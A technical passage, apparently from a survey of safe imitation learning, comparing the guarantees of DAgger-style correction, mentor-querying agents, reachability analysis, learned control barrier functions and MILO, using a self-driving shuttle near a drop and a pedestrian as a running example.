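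Their analysis uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution covers another. If the error per step lies between 0 and 1, the policy's total error on its own trips differs from its total error on the noisy demonstrations by at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

When the expert always takes the same action in a given state and there is no noise, the expert could never produce a trip on which the policy acts differently, so the divergence is infinite. Normally distributed noise makes every deviation possible, so the divergence can be finite. Since no total can exceed $T$, the bound is informative only if the divergence is below 2.

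On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5% during training, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. When human teachers trained a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART improved performance over cloning by an average of 62%.

The noise technically brings the drop into the demonstrator's support, but with negligible probability. If the noise typically moves the shuttle by 20 centimetres and the edge is 2 metres away, reaching it takes a disturbance of ten standard deviations, which has a probability below $10^{-22}$. Steering noise also doesn't make pedestrians step out more often. DART protects against drift as well as DAgger does, with much less danger in training, but it adds no information about either catastrophe.

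### Does interaction help at all?

For years, the main theoretical argument for DAgger was that its loss grows with $T$ and cloning's with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues' analysis of log loss closed much of that gap. With $N$ trajectories, a deterministic expert and a finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the expert's policy, the two bounds are of order

$$\frac{R\ln|\Pi|}{N}\ \text{ for cloning} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{u\,T\ln|\Pi|}{N}\ \text{ for DAgger},$$

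where $R$ is the range of the total reward. If each step can cost up to 1, then $R = T$, and with $u = 1$ the two are equal. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general when we count trajectories, unless we assume more about the policy class. They still expect interaction to help in practice, for example by exploring more states or when the class cannot represent the expert.

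Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue that trajectories are the wrong unit. Labelling 1,000 states is much more work than labelling one. Their algorithm STAGGER lets the current policy make a trip, picks one state from it at random, asks the expert for the action there and updates the policy. After $n$ labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\,\frac{\ln|\Pi| + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

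For a class of one million policies, with $\delta = 0.05$, a million labels, $T = 1{,}000$ and $u = 1$, the bound is about 0.02 units. If the company uses its million labels for 1,000 complete demonstrations instead, the short argument for deterministic cloning gives about 17 units. An interactive label may cost more than a recorded one. If it costs $C$ times as much, Li and Zhang show that STAGGER has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$, which is 1,000 here.

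On the catastrophe scale, however, $R = 1$, and a single fatal mistake makes $u = 1$ as well. The ratio $R/u$ is then 1, and $C$ is never less than 1, so STAGGER loses the advantage over cloning that it has when mistakes are easy to repair. The bounds for a million labels are 0.020 with STAGGER and 0.017 with cloning.

Li and Zhang also count only labels, not the driving needed to collect them. Since STAGGER collects one label per trip, a million labels require a million trips by unfinished policies. The number of trips didn't matter in their tests on four simulated walking and running tasks, where falls do no damage. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of the tasks with half as many labels.

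Their second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, starts with recorded demonstrations and discards every policy that disagrees with them before collecting any labels from the expert. To show why this can matter, Li and Zhang construct a problem in which the expert usually drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Sometimes the vehicle slides onto a safe slope, where a wrong action leads only to a rest area. The expert never enters the rest area, so a cloned policy that ends up there hasn't learned how to leave. STAGGER can learn how to leave, but its early policies keep driving off the cliff and learn little from each trip. WARM-STAGGER learns the correct actions along the cliff from the recordings and needs only a few labels for the rest area.

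In this problem, which has $S$ states, cloning can still lose on the order of $T$ after a number of demonstrations proportional to $S$, and STAGGER can lose as much after a number of labels proportional to $TS$. WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with about $S/T$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and a constant number of labels.

In this example, the recordings can teach the policy to avoid the fall because the expert drives right beside the cliff on every trip. The shuttle's driver, however, keeps well away from the drop, so the company's recordings contain no correct actions for the last moments before a fall.

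### Robots that learn from corrections

Recent work on robots uses corrections mainly to raise success rates on everyday tasks. *Recova* (2026) trained robots on tasks such as stacking rings and handling mahjong tiles. Fine-tuning on DAgger-style corrections raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding separate skills for recovering from failures raised it to 87.5%. On one task, a person had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

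*Pixel-UMI* (2026) measured average progress through two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. Progress rose from 6.8% after training on human demonstrations to 50.7% after one round of correction and 79.8% after two. Training only on the segments where a person intervened gave 69.8% after two rounds, so the rest of each corrected run also helped. Each round let the robot get further into the task, where it made new mistakes for the person to correct.

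Other results are more modest. In *CARE* (2026), a real two-arm robot trained on corrective trajectories succeeded in 50.0% of trials on average across four tasks, up from 30.8%. With a different base model, the rate rose from 18.8% to 31.3%. *DreamVLA* (2026) reports that after two rounds of DAgger, a simulated humanoid pressed a button in 62% of trials and opened a drawer in 54%, but walked to an object and picked it up in only 7%.

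Poor corrections can make a policy worse. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), a policy trained without corrections succeeded in 62.7% of trials. When the researchers labelled failed states with actions copied from similar human examples, without adapting them to the scene, the success rate fell to 58.7%. They also classed some failed states as unrecoverable because the scene had changed irreversibly, so no later action could correct them.

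Filtering affects this kind of data as well. *DreamVLA* kept only successful corrective trajectories, and *Recova* let operators discard episodes. Discarding failed recovery attempts leaves no record in the data of which states are unrecoverable.

Some teams use the rate of human intervention to decide when to stop collecting data, as *DeMaVLA* (2026) suggests for a clothes-folding robot with human-gated correction. This rate is a sensible measure of how often the robot makes ordinary mistakes. But *Recova*'s seven episodes without a takeover are consistent with a true takeover rate of up to 35%. Even 1,000 shuttle trips without a takeover would be consistent with a pedestrian appearing on 0.3% of trips and a policy that never brakes for one.

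## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

DAgger's guarantee applies to the policy that training produces. If the shuttle goes over the drop in an early round, the fall doesn't count against the bound. A shuttle that learns while carrying passengers needs a guarantee that covers the learning period too, because it gets only one attempt. Some researchers therefore let the learner stop before it acts and ask a person, the mentor, what to do.

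### Heaven or Hell

Theorists usually judge such a learner by its regret, which is the total reward of a reference policy minus the learner's total. A good guarantee is that the average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this is impossible without further assumptions. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the same difficulty with two environments that differ only in which action leads to the trap. Any learner that doesn't know which environment it is in must have regret proportional to $T$ in at least one of them.

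Most guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that errors can be repaired. Some assume that the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, as a video game does. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A third group compares the learner with the reference policy only in states the learner has reached. By that measure, once an agent is in Hell it performs perfectly, because all its actions there are equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, so on the shuttle's route such an algorithm would sooner or later try the drop.

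### Asking in unfamiliar states

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor, before each action, to show what they would do in the current state. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, which never resets, and may never see the same state twice. Here $T$ is the number of steps in the agent's lifetime.

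Let $p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids a catastrophe at that step. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of $p_{\text{safe}}$ over all $T$ steps. A risk of one in a million at every step therefore gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a million steps. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues require the total added risk compared with the mentor's, and not just the average per step, to go to zero as $T$ grows.

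To decide when to ask, the agent needs some way to apply what it learned in one state to another. The two papers assume local generalisation. If $\pi_M$ is the mentor's policy, there is a constant $\lambda$ such that for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\,p_{\text{safe}}(s,\pi_M(s)) - p_{\text{safe}}(s,\pi_M(s'))\,\big| \le \lambda\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The left side is the change in risk from using the mentor's advice for $s'$ in state $s$. Advice for a nearby state is almost as good as advice for the current one, but it becomes less reliable as the states get farther apart. For example, if a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, a 3.1 mm spot in the same place is probably harmless too.

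The algorithm combines a default learner, which would do well if no mistake were fatal, with a test of familiarity:

1. The default learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this state is further away than a threshold $\theta$, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
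4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The default learner needs examples, so the agent also queries the mentor at about $k$ randomly chosen steps.

The familiarity test limits the harm from each mistake. The agent acts without asking only if the mentor chose the same action in some state at most $\theta$ away, so the action adds a risk of at most $\lambda\theta$. If the default learner makes $W$ mistakes, the total added risk is at most $\lambda\theta W$. The random queries keep $W$ to order $T/k$, up to a logarithmic factor.

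A smaller $\theta$ makes each mistake cheaper but requires more questions. If a state consists of $n$ numbers, the count of separate regions to ask about grows like $1/\theta^n$. With $n = 10$, halving $\theta$ multiplies it by 1,024. To balance the two, Plaut and colleagues set $\theta = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Up to constants and logarithms, this gives

$$\text{added risk} \sim T^{-1/(2n+2)}, \qquad \text{queries} \sim T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

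The added risk over the agent's whole life and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero. In the earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the exponents are $-1/(2n+1)$ for the risk and $(4n+1)/(4n+2)$ for the queries, so the agent takes a little less risk and asks more often.

Both results require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if its Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, is finite. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the states are not too concentrated in a small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of states to which the class can assign actions in every possible combination.

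Plaut and colleagues prove that some restriction of this kind is necessary. Without one, any agent whose share of queries goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each of many sections of that range has its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks only 100 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,900 sections, so it is wrong about half a million times. With $\lambda = 1$, each wrong action adds an average risk of 0.000025. These risks add up to 12.5, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-12.5}$, or four in a million.

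### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that never moves might avoid every catastrophe and still be useless. Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm with a small added risk in every problem of the kind above must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{regret} \le (T+1)\times\text{added risk}.$$

The formula follows from treating any departure from the mentor's course as the catastrophe. Suppose the agent and the mentor start in the same state and meet the same chance events wherever possible. They can then separate only when the agent takes a different action. This result applies local generalisation to the probabilities of the next state, which limits the chance of separating at such a step to $\lambda\theta$. The chance that they ever separate is therefore at most $\lambda\theta W$, and a separation loses at most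 the reward of all $T$ steps. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for errors in the rewards themselves.

This regret compares the states the agent reaches with those the mentor would have reached. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, every step the agent spends in Hell adds to the regret.

Multiplying the added risk by $T$ gives a regret of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind that allows both infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

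### The price of dimension

The exponent $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$ is close to 1 unless $n$ is very small. With $n = 10$ and a million steps, the regret per step is

$$T^{-1/22} = 10^{-6/22} \approx 0.53$$

before constants and logarithms, out of a maximum reward of 1. The bound on the share of steps with a query is also about 0.53. Reducing either number to 0.01 would take $100^{22} = 10^{44}$ steps. With $n = 1$, a million steps give about 0.03.

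Ten numbers are hardly enough to describe a street, let alone a camera image. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds barely sublinear when $n$ is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could help a great deal, because the agent would no longer have to ask for help throughout the whole space.

### Other learners with a mentor

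Kosoy gave earlier guarantees of this kind, as did *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). These guarantees use a list of hypotheses that must include the truth, instead of a distance between states.

| | Assumption about the mentor | Assumption about the world | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
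| Plaut and colleagues | Policy belongs to a known, learnable class | Local generalisation | Average reward approaches the mentor's; queries become rare |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | One of finitely many known models | Reward approaches the best possible; few queries |
| Cohen and Hutter | Policy belongs to a countable class | Belongs to a countable class of models | Value eventually at least matches the mentor's; agent probably causes no unprecedented event |
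| Cohen and colleagues | Policy belongs to a countable class | Treats the same action alike, whoever chose it | What is very unlikely under the mentor stays unlikely; queries become rare |

Kosoy's agent follows the best policy for a hypothesis drawn from its current beliefs. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it hands the decision to the mentor. The mentor can be unskilled, provided they never enter a trap and have at least some fixed probability of taking the best action in every state. The agent can therefore end up much better than its mentor. But the bound on regret grows as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and a planning horizon of a million steps, the bound is about thirty times the largest possible regret, even before counting its other factors.

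Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps the most probable world-models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its beliefs, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Consider an event that has never happened, such as carrying on towards a pedestrian. Every world-model has a twin that is identical until this event and gives zero reward forever after it. The agent's experience can't count against the twin until the event occurs. If $\beta$ is large enough, the agent therefore keeps the twin in its set and avoids the event. The agent is careful because it considers the same kind of fatal world that prevented a useful certificate in the two-worlds argument.

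Braking for a pedestrian may be just as unprecedented, so a twin exists for that too. If every action has a worst case of zero, the agent defers to the mentor. The probability that it ever causes a given unprecedented event is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true model and $c$ is the twin's prior probability as a fraction of $w$. With $w = 0.01$ and $c = 0.001$, a limit of 5% requires $\beta = 0.9999995$. The guarantee covers only the first occurrence. Once the mentor has caused an event, the agent may repeat it. The agent is also an idealisation that nobody could compute for a realistic class of models, and the results about reward and queries hold only in the limit.

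Cohen and colleagues apply the same caution to imitation. Their agent takes the most plausible models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks the mentor for help with the remaining probability. If one model puts the probability of braking at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.2, with driving on as the only alternative, the agent brakes with probability 0.2, drives on with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7.

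As long as the true model is among those the agent considers, the agent never takes an action that the mentor would never take, so if the mentor has no chance of reaching the drop, neither does the agent. The true model stays among those considered for the agent's whole life with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is now the true model's prior probability and $\alpha$ is a setting that controls how many models the agent considers. With $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, this probability is at least 99%.

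The theoretical limit on queries is very loose. It bounds the sum of the cubed query probabilities at about $5\times10^{15}$ with those settings and two actions, so an agent could ask for help at every step for that many steps without exceeding it. In a simulation with about half a million models, in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for fussy clients, the learner asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

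Unlike the five networks that would all have driven on, these agents are assumed to have the true model on their list. If one model on the list is right about the pedestrian and still plausible, its prediction differs from the others' and the agent asks for help.

### Whether the shuttle would ask in time

Suppose the shuttle uses the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, describes each state with ten numbers, and runs for $T$ = one million steps. The threshold $\theta$ is then $T^{-1/11}$, or about 0.28.

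There is usually some warning before the drop, because the shuttle drifts towards it gradually. If one unit of the state corresponds to 5 metres of sideways movement, the shuttle asks for help when it is about 1.4 metres off course, before it reaches the edge at 2 metres. If one unit corresponds to 10 metres, it would ask only at about 2.8 metres, after it has gone over. The formula for $\theta$ doesn't depend on where the edge is, so someone has to choose units that make dangerous differences large.

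If one of the ten numbers is the free distance ahead, as a fraction of 100 metres, a pedestrian who suddenly appears 8 metres away changes it from 1 to 0.08. This change is far above the threshold, so the shuttle asks for help. With raw images, the distance between states is much less useful. In an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a pedestrian who changes 100 pixels by 0.5 moves the state by 5 units. A slight change in daylight that alters every pixel by 0.05 moves it just as far. A threshold low enough to catch the pedestrian would therefore also make the shuttle ask for help whenever a passing cloud changes the light by that much.

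The theorem still holds when the distance is poor, but it then gives no protection. Suppose the state with the pedestrian is only 0.1 units from a clear road. Braking is safe there and driving on is fatal, so $\lambda$ must be at least 10. With $\lambda = 10$, the limit on the risk from one mistake, $\lambda\theta$, is 2.8, which is above 1 and so does not rule out a collision that is sure to happen. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm relies on perfect distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. In the earlier paper, they also leave open whether existing detectors measure a distance for which local generalisation holds.

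The model also assumes that nothing changes while the agent waits for the mentor's answer. At 20 km/h, the shuttle covers 11 metres in two seconds, so a remote supervisor who takes two seconds to answer is too late if the pedestrian is 8 metres away. A safety driver on board might be quick enough, but would have to be ready on every trip, since nobody knows in advance which trip will need an answer. So even if the agent asks less and less often, the company may not save any of the mentor's time.

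Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. Their agent either follows an existing policy, which can have unlimited losses, or abstains for a reward of zero. It acts only near familiar inputs where the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. For a fixed distribution of inputs, its average regret goes to zero, though the bound again gets much worse as the dimension grows. They prove that no algorithm can have this guarantee if every input is far from familiar ones. The approach also needs an option that is always safe. For the shuttle this would probably be stopping, which is right for the pedestrian but could be fatal on a railway crossing.

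Even a quick answer is only as good as the mentor's judgement. Regret measures the gap between the agent and the mentor, so if the human driver would brake hard on black ice and skid, an agent with no regret may do the same. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should build it. Gated methods such as HG-DAgger also require a person to notice that the policy is heading for trouble. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never choose it themselves. Asking the mentor to choose the action avoids this difficulty, but only in the situations where the agent asks.

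A learner that asks for help can do better than any offline bound allows. Clean recordings could not show whether braking or driving on was the fatal choice, but the mentor can tell the agent when the pedestrian appears. The agent's safety then depends on whether it asks and whether a correct answer arrives in time, regardless of whether the recordings include a pedestrian.

Suppose the shuttle asks in 99% of encounters, the mentor responds correctly and in time in 95% of those, and every other encounter ends in a collision. Each encounter then has about a 6% chance of a collision, which gives 0.6 expected collisions in the fleet's 100,000 trips. The company cannot estimate either percentage from recordings with no pedestrian. It would have to stage encounters with dummies, and by the rule of three, even 300 of these without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 1%.

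## Assumptions that extend an offline bound to unseen states

A learner that asks for help needs someone to answer. If the shuttle company has only recordings, it needs an assumption that rules out the fatal world of the two-worlds argument, where carrying on towards a pedestrian kills someone. Researchers have used several such assumptions, each of which gives a limit or an estimate for unrecorded situations but fails for some hazards.

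### Similar states have similar outcomes

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a new policy would do from records made under an old one. Most methods require overlap, which means that the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new one might take. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, replace this requirement with smoothness. Let $h(x)$ be the expected harm from an action in state $x$. They assume that for some constant $L$ and some measure of distance $d$,

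$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le L\,d(x,x') \quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

The harm in an unseen state $x$ is then at most

$$\min_{i}\,\big[h(x_i) + L\,d(x,x_i)\big],$$

where the $x_i$ are the states in which the records show that action. Every recorded state sets a limit, and the lowest limit counts. Unseen states don't tighten one another's limits, because a detour through another unseen state is never shorter than the direct route. Khan and colleagues prove that nothing tighter follows from the assumption, even with unlimited data.

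Suppose the recordings cover positions up to 0.5 metres from the centre of the lane, all harmless, and the edge of the drop is 2 metres from the centre. Assuming harm rises by at most 0.1 per metre ($L = 0.1$), the chance of a catastrophe at 2.1 metres is at most 0.16, but the true chance is 1. A valid $L$ must allow harm to jump from 0 to 1 at the edge. Even $L = 10$ per metre, which spreads the jump over ten centimetres, makes the bound useless more than ten centimetres beyond the recorded positions.

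The assumption concerns average harm, which helps a little. If gusts and steering errors move the shuttle by about 20 centimetres (one standard deviation), the chance of going over the edge rises gradually as the intended position moves towards it, by at most about 2 per metre. The limit then stays below 1 for half a metre beyond the recordings, still a metre short of the edge.

Data can sometimes reveal that $L$ is too small. Khan and colleagues tested this on a standard set of 1,299 labelled observations with eight features, where an action is a guess at the label. The old policy never made a guess that a fitted model gave a probability below 5%, but the new policy sometimes did. With $L = 4$, the range contained the new policy's true value (to within 0.01) in 68% of samples of 1,000 and 98% of samples of 10,000. With $L = 2$, it did so in 86% of samples of 5,000 but only about 10% of samples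 of 10,000. In most of the larger samples, the fitted outcomes varied faster than $L = 2$ allows even where the policies overlapped, so no valid range existed.

The drop gives no such warning. Harm is zero everywhere the driver goes, so the recordings are consistent with $L = 0$.

Khan and colleagues also consider monotonicity, the assumption that the outcome never falls along some ordering, such as a medical risk score. If harm never falls as the shuttle gets closer to the edge, evidence that driving 1.5 metres from it is safe would show that every position nearer the centre is safe too. But safe driving near the centre doesn't limit the possible harm at 1.5 metres, so someone would first have to drive close to the drop to get that evidence.

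Both versions apply to single decisions, not to whole trips in which each action determines the next state. Relying on smoothness also requires a lot of data when states are complicated. When ten numbers describe each state, the mean squared error of the estimated limit shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/6}$ for $n$ records, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many records.

### Known physics and a list of forbidden states

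Engineers can often predict a vehicle's motion without any demonstrations. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), explains reachability analysis, which assumes that the equations of motion are known, that disturbances stay within known limits, and that someone has listed the states to avoid. The analysis works backwards from these forbidden states to find every state from which a disturbance could force the system into one of them despite the best possible control. In the tutorial's example, two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. One aircraft is the controller, and the other is treated as the disturbance.

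The calculation treats the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Let $g(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the forbidden region, with negative values inside it. The controller maximizes the smallest value of $g$ during the run, and the disturbance, which may respond instantly to the controller, minimizes it. If the result is positive, the system can stay out of the forbidden region whatever the disturbance does, and the solution includes a controller that achieves this.

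Suppose the shuttle is moving sideways towards the drop at 1 metre per second. Its steering can slow this motion at 2 metres per second squared, but gusts can reduce this to as little as 1.5. The shuttle then needs up to $1^2/(2 \times 1.5) \approx 0.33$ metres to stop the drift. A controller that always turns back before it is this close to the drop never goes over.

The same method covers the pedestrian if we treat stepping out as a disturbance. Suppose pedestrians may appear as close as 4 metres ahead, and the shuttle brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The shuttle can always stop in time if it passes the van at no more than 21 km/h. So the company can certify the shuttle's response to an encounter that isn't in its recordings.

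This certificate depends on the numbers supplied. On a wet road where the shuttle brakes only half as hard, stopping from 21 km/h takes 6.8 metres. The certificate depends just as much on the list of forbidden states. If the list includes people and vehicles but not open manholes, the controller may drive the shuttle into one.

Computation is another obstacle, because the classical method divides the state space into a grid. With 100 values per variable, three variables give a million cells and ten give $10^{20}$. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still cites this exponential growth as the reason the classical method is limited to systems with few variables.

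### Barriers learned from demonstrations

A control barrier function certifies a region without solving the whole game. It is a function $h$ (no longer the harm) that is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary. In a simple version, every state in the region must have an available action for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa\,h,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If the controller always takes such an action, then $h(x_t) \ge h(x_0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, so $h$ never becomes negative and the system never leaves. For the shuttle, $h$ could be the distance to a safety line beside the drop. With $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the shuttle may approach the line at up to 50 centimetres per second from a metre away, but at only 5 centimetres per second from ten centimetres away.

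Finding a valid $h$ is difficult for most systems. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn one from recordings of safe behaviour, assuming that the dynamics are known. Their $h$ must satisfy three requirements:

- It is clearly positive at recorded states, except those too close to the boundary of the data.
- It is clearly negative at sample points in a thin layer around the data.
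- At every recorded state, the expert's own action satisfies the barrier condition with some margin.

These requirements apply only at sample points. Robey and colleagues use a smoothness argument to cover the states in between. If the margin is $m$ and the expression in the barrier condition changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the condition holds everywhere within $m/L$ of a recorded state. This is safer than assuming that harm is smooth, because the expression depends only on the known dynamics and the learned function. Engineers can therefore calculate or bound $L$, although this is hard for large neural networks.

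The method treats the thin layer around the data as unsafe, although nobody observed any harm there, so that the certified region stays close to recorded states, all of which were safe. This works well for the drop, because the controller keeps the shuttle where drivers have been. It fails for a pedestrian who appears in no recording. When the pedestrian steps out, the state jumps outside the certified region whatever the controller does, and a model of the vehicle alone doesn't include such jumps.

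The recorded states must also be close together. In a test with two state variables, Robey and colleagues used recorded states about 0.017 apart and verified all the conditions of their theorem. Covering a region one unit wide at that spacing takes roughly 3,600 points with two variables and 47 billion with six. Demonstrations need to cover only the part of the region that matters, which reduces these numbers. Robey and colleagues also advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from unsafe states, which ordinary driving rarely shows.

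*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement for exact dynamics by allowing errors with known bounds in the models of the vehicle and its sensors. The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator with camera images. The error bounds still have to hold in states near the data where nobody has measured the errors.

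### When the physics is learned too

Some robots handle objects whose behaviour is hard to describe with equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) replaces the equations with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a set of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. It also replaces the written list of failures with a classifier trained to recognise them. In one experiment the compressed state had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the solution is approximate.

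A world model can be badly wrong about failures missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained such a model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden areas. For actions that would drive the car into that area, the model predicted images of the car jumping to a safe place. A safety filter based on these predictions would let the car enter the area.

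Seo and colleagues address this by treating uncertain predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next state, and forbid any action for which the predictions differ too much. They tested this on a simulated robot that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. The robot failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that used the world model's predictions without accounting for uncertainty, and in 20% with one that avoided uncertain predictions. They state that they have no formal guarantee for the whole system.

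### Penalising what the model does not know

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, prove a bound for a learner that avoids uncertain predictions. Their method, MILO, uses a small set of the expert's states and actions and a large set of transitions, which may come from much worse drivers. Each transition records a state, an action and the next state. The learner uses the large set to learn how the world works and the small set to learn how to behave in it.

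MILO fits a model $\hat p$ of the transitions and needs a number $\sigma(s,a)$ that bounds its error:

$$\sum_{s'} \big|\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \min\{\sigma(s,a),\,2\}.$$

The sum can never exceed 2. When there are finitely many states, $\sigma$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the action appears in the data. With 100 states, ten actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the error is 2 for an action that never appears, about 0.64 for one that appears 100 times and about 0.06 for one that appears 10,000 times.

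The penalty for an action is $T\min\{\sigma(s,a),2\}$. The factor $T$ is there because each step costs at most 1, so one wrong prediction can hide a cost of up to $T$ over the rest of the trip. MILO then looks for a policy that, inside the model, costs about as little as the expert under every cost function in a class $\mathcal F$, with the penalties included. If $n_E$ is the number of recorded expert pairs, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

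$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\min\{\sigma(s,a),1\}\big] + 2T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_E}}.$$

The first term averages the uncertainty only over the expert's states and actions. If we ignore sampling error, this follows from three facts. The penalties are large enough that no policy's real cost exceeds its penalised cost in the model. The expert's policy is one of the candidates, so the chosen policy's penalised cost, measured against the expert's recordings, is no higher than the expert's. The expert's penalised cost exceeds its real cost only because of uncertainty along the expert's path. The large data set therefore has to cover the expert's behaviour but not every possible action, a condition Chang and colleagues call partial coverage.

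The result is still relative to the demonstrator because no recording includes the true cost. Chang and colleagues assume only that this cost belongs to $\mathcal F$, and the poor drivers' recordings can't be used to identify it. They also assume that the true dynamics and the expert's policy belong to known classes.

With $T = 1{,}000$, MILO's penalty for steering off the road where nobody has driven is 2,000 units, twice the cost of the worst possible trip. The penalty therefore strongly favours policies that avoid the drop, even if nobody has listed it as a danger. But like the penalty Kim and colleagues proposed for unvisited pairs, it doesn't favour braking for a pedestrian who appears in none of the data. These encounters make up one step in a million, which adds $8 \times 1{,}000^2 \times 0.000001 = 8$ units to the bound. Hitting every pedestrian who steps out would cost at most 0.1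 units per trip on average, so the bound allows it.

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots. The large data sets came from policies that scored between 25% and 66% of the expert's performance. MILO came close to the expert on three tasks and beat behaviour cloning on all five. It performed worse when the data had poorer coverage. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it reached 96% of the expert's score with the original data but only 1% when the data came from a policy about half as good. On a four-legged robot, the same change lowered the score only from 102% to 99%, but data from random actions reduced it to 21%.

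In these experiments, $\sigma$ was the largest disagreement within an ensemble of networks, which is not a proven bound on the model's error. MILO can therefore miss a mistake that all its networks share, as can the robot-gated methods that call an expert.

### Safe demonstrators with different goals

As we saw, Lindner and colleagues certify any policy whose feature counts are a weighted average of safe demonstrators' counts. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of those counts, and the proof takes three lines. Suppose every demonstrator keeps expected cost $j$, which has feature weights $c_j$, at or below a cap $\xi_j$. If $\mu(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mu(\pi_i)$ for some $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, then

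$$\begin{aligned} c_j\cdot\mu(\pi) &= c_j\cdot\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mu(\pi_i)\\ &= \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(c_j\cdot\mu(\pi_i)\big)\\ &\le \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i\,\xi_j = \xi_j. \end{aligned}$$

The new policy therefore stays within every cap, even if nobody knows the weights or the caps. The proof doesn't refer to individual states, so this holds even if the policy visits states that no demonstrator visited.

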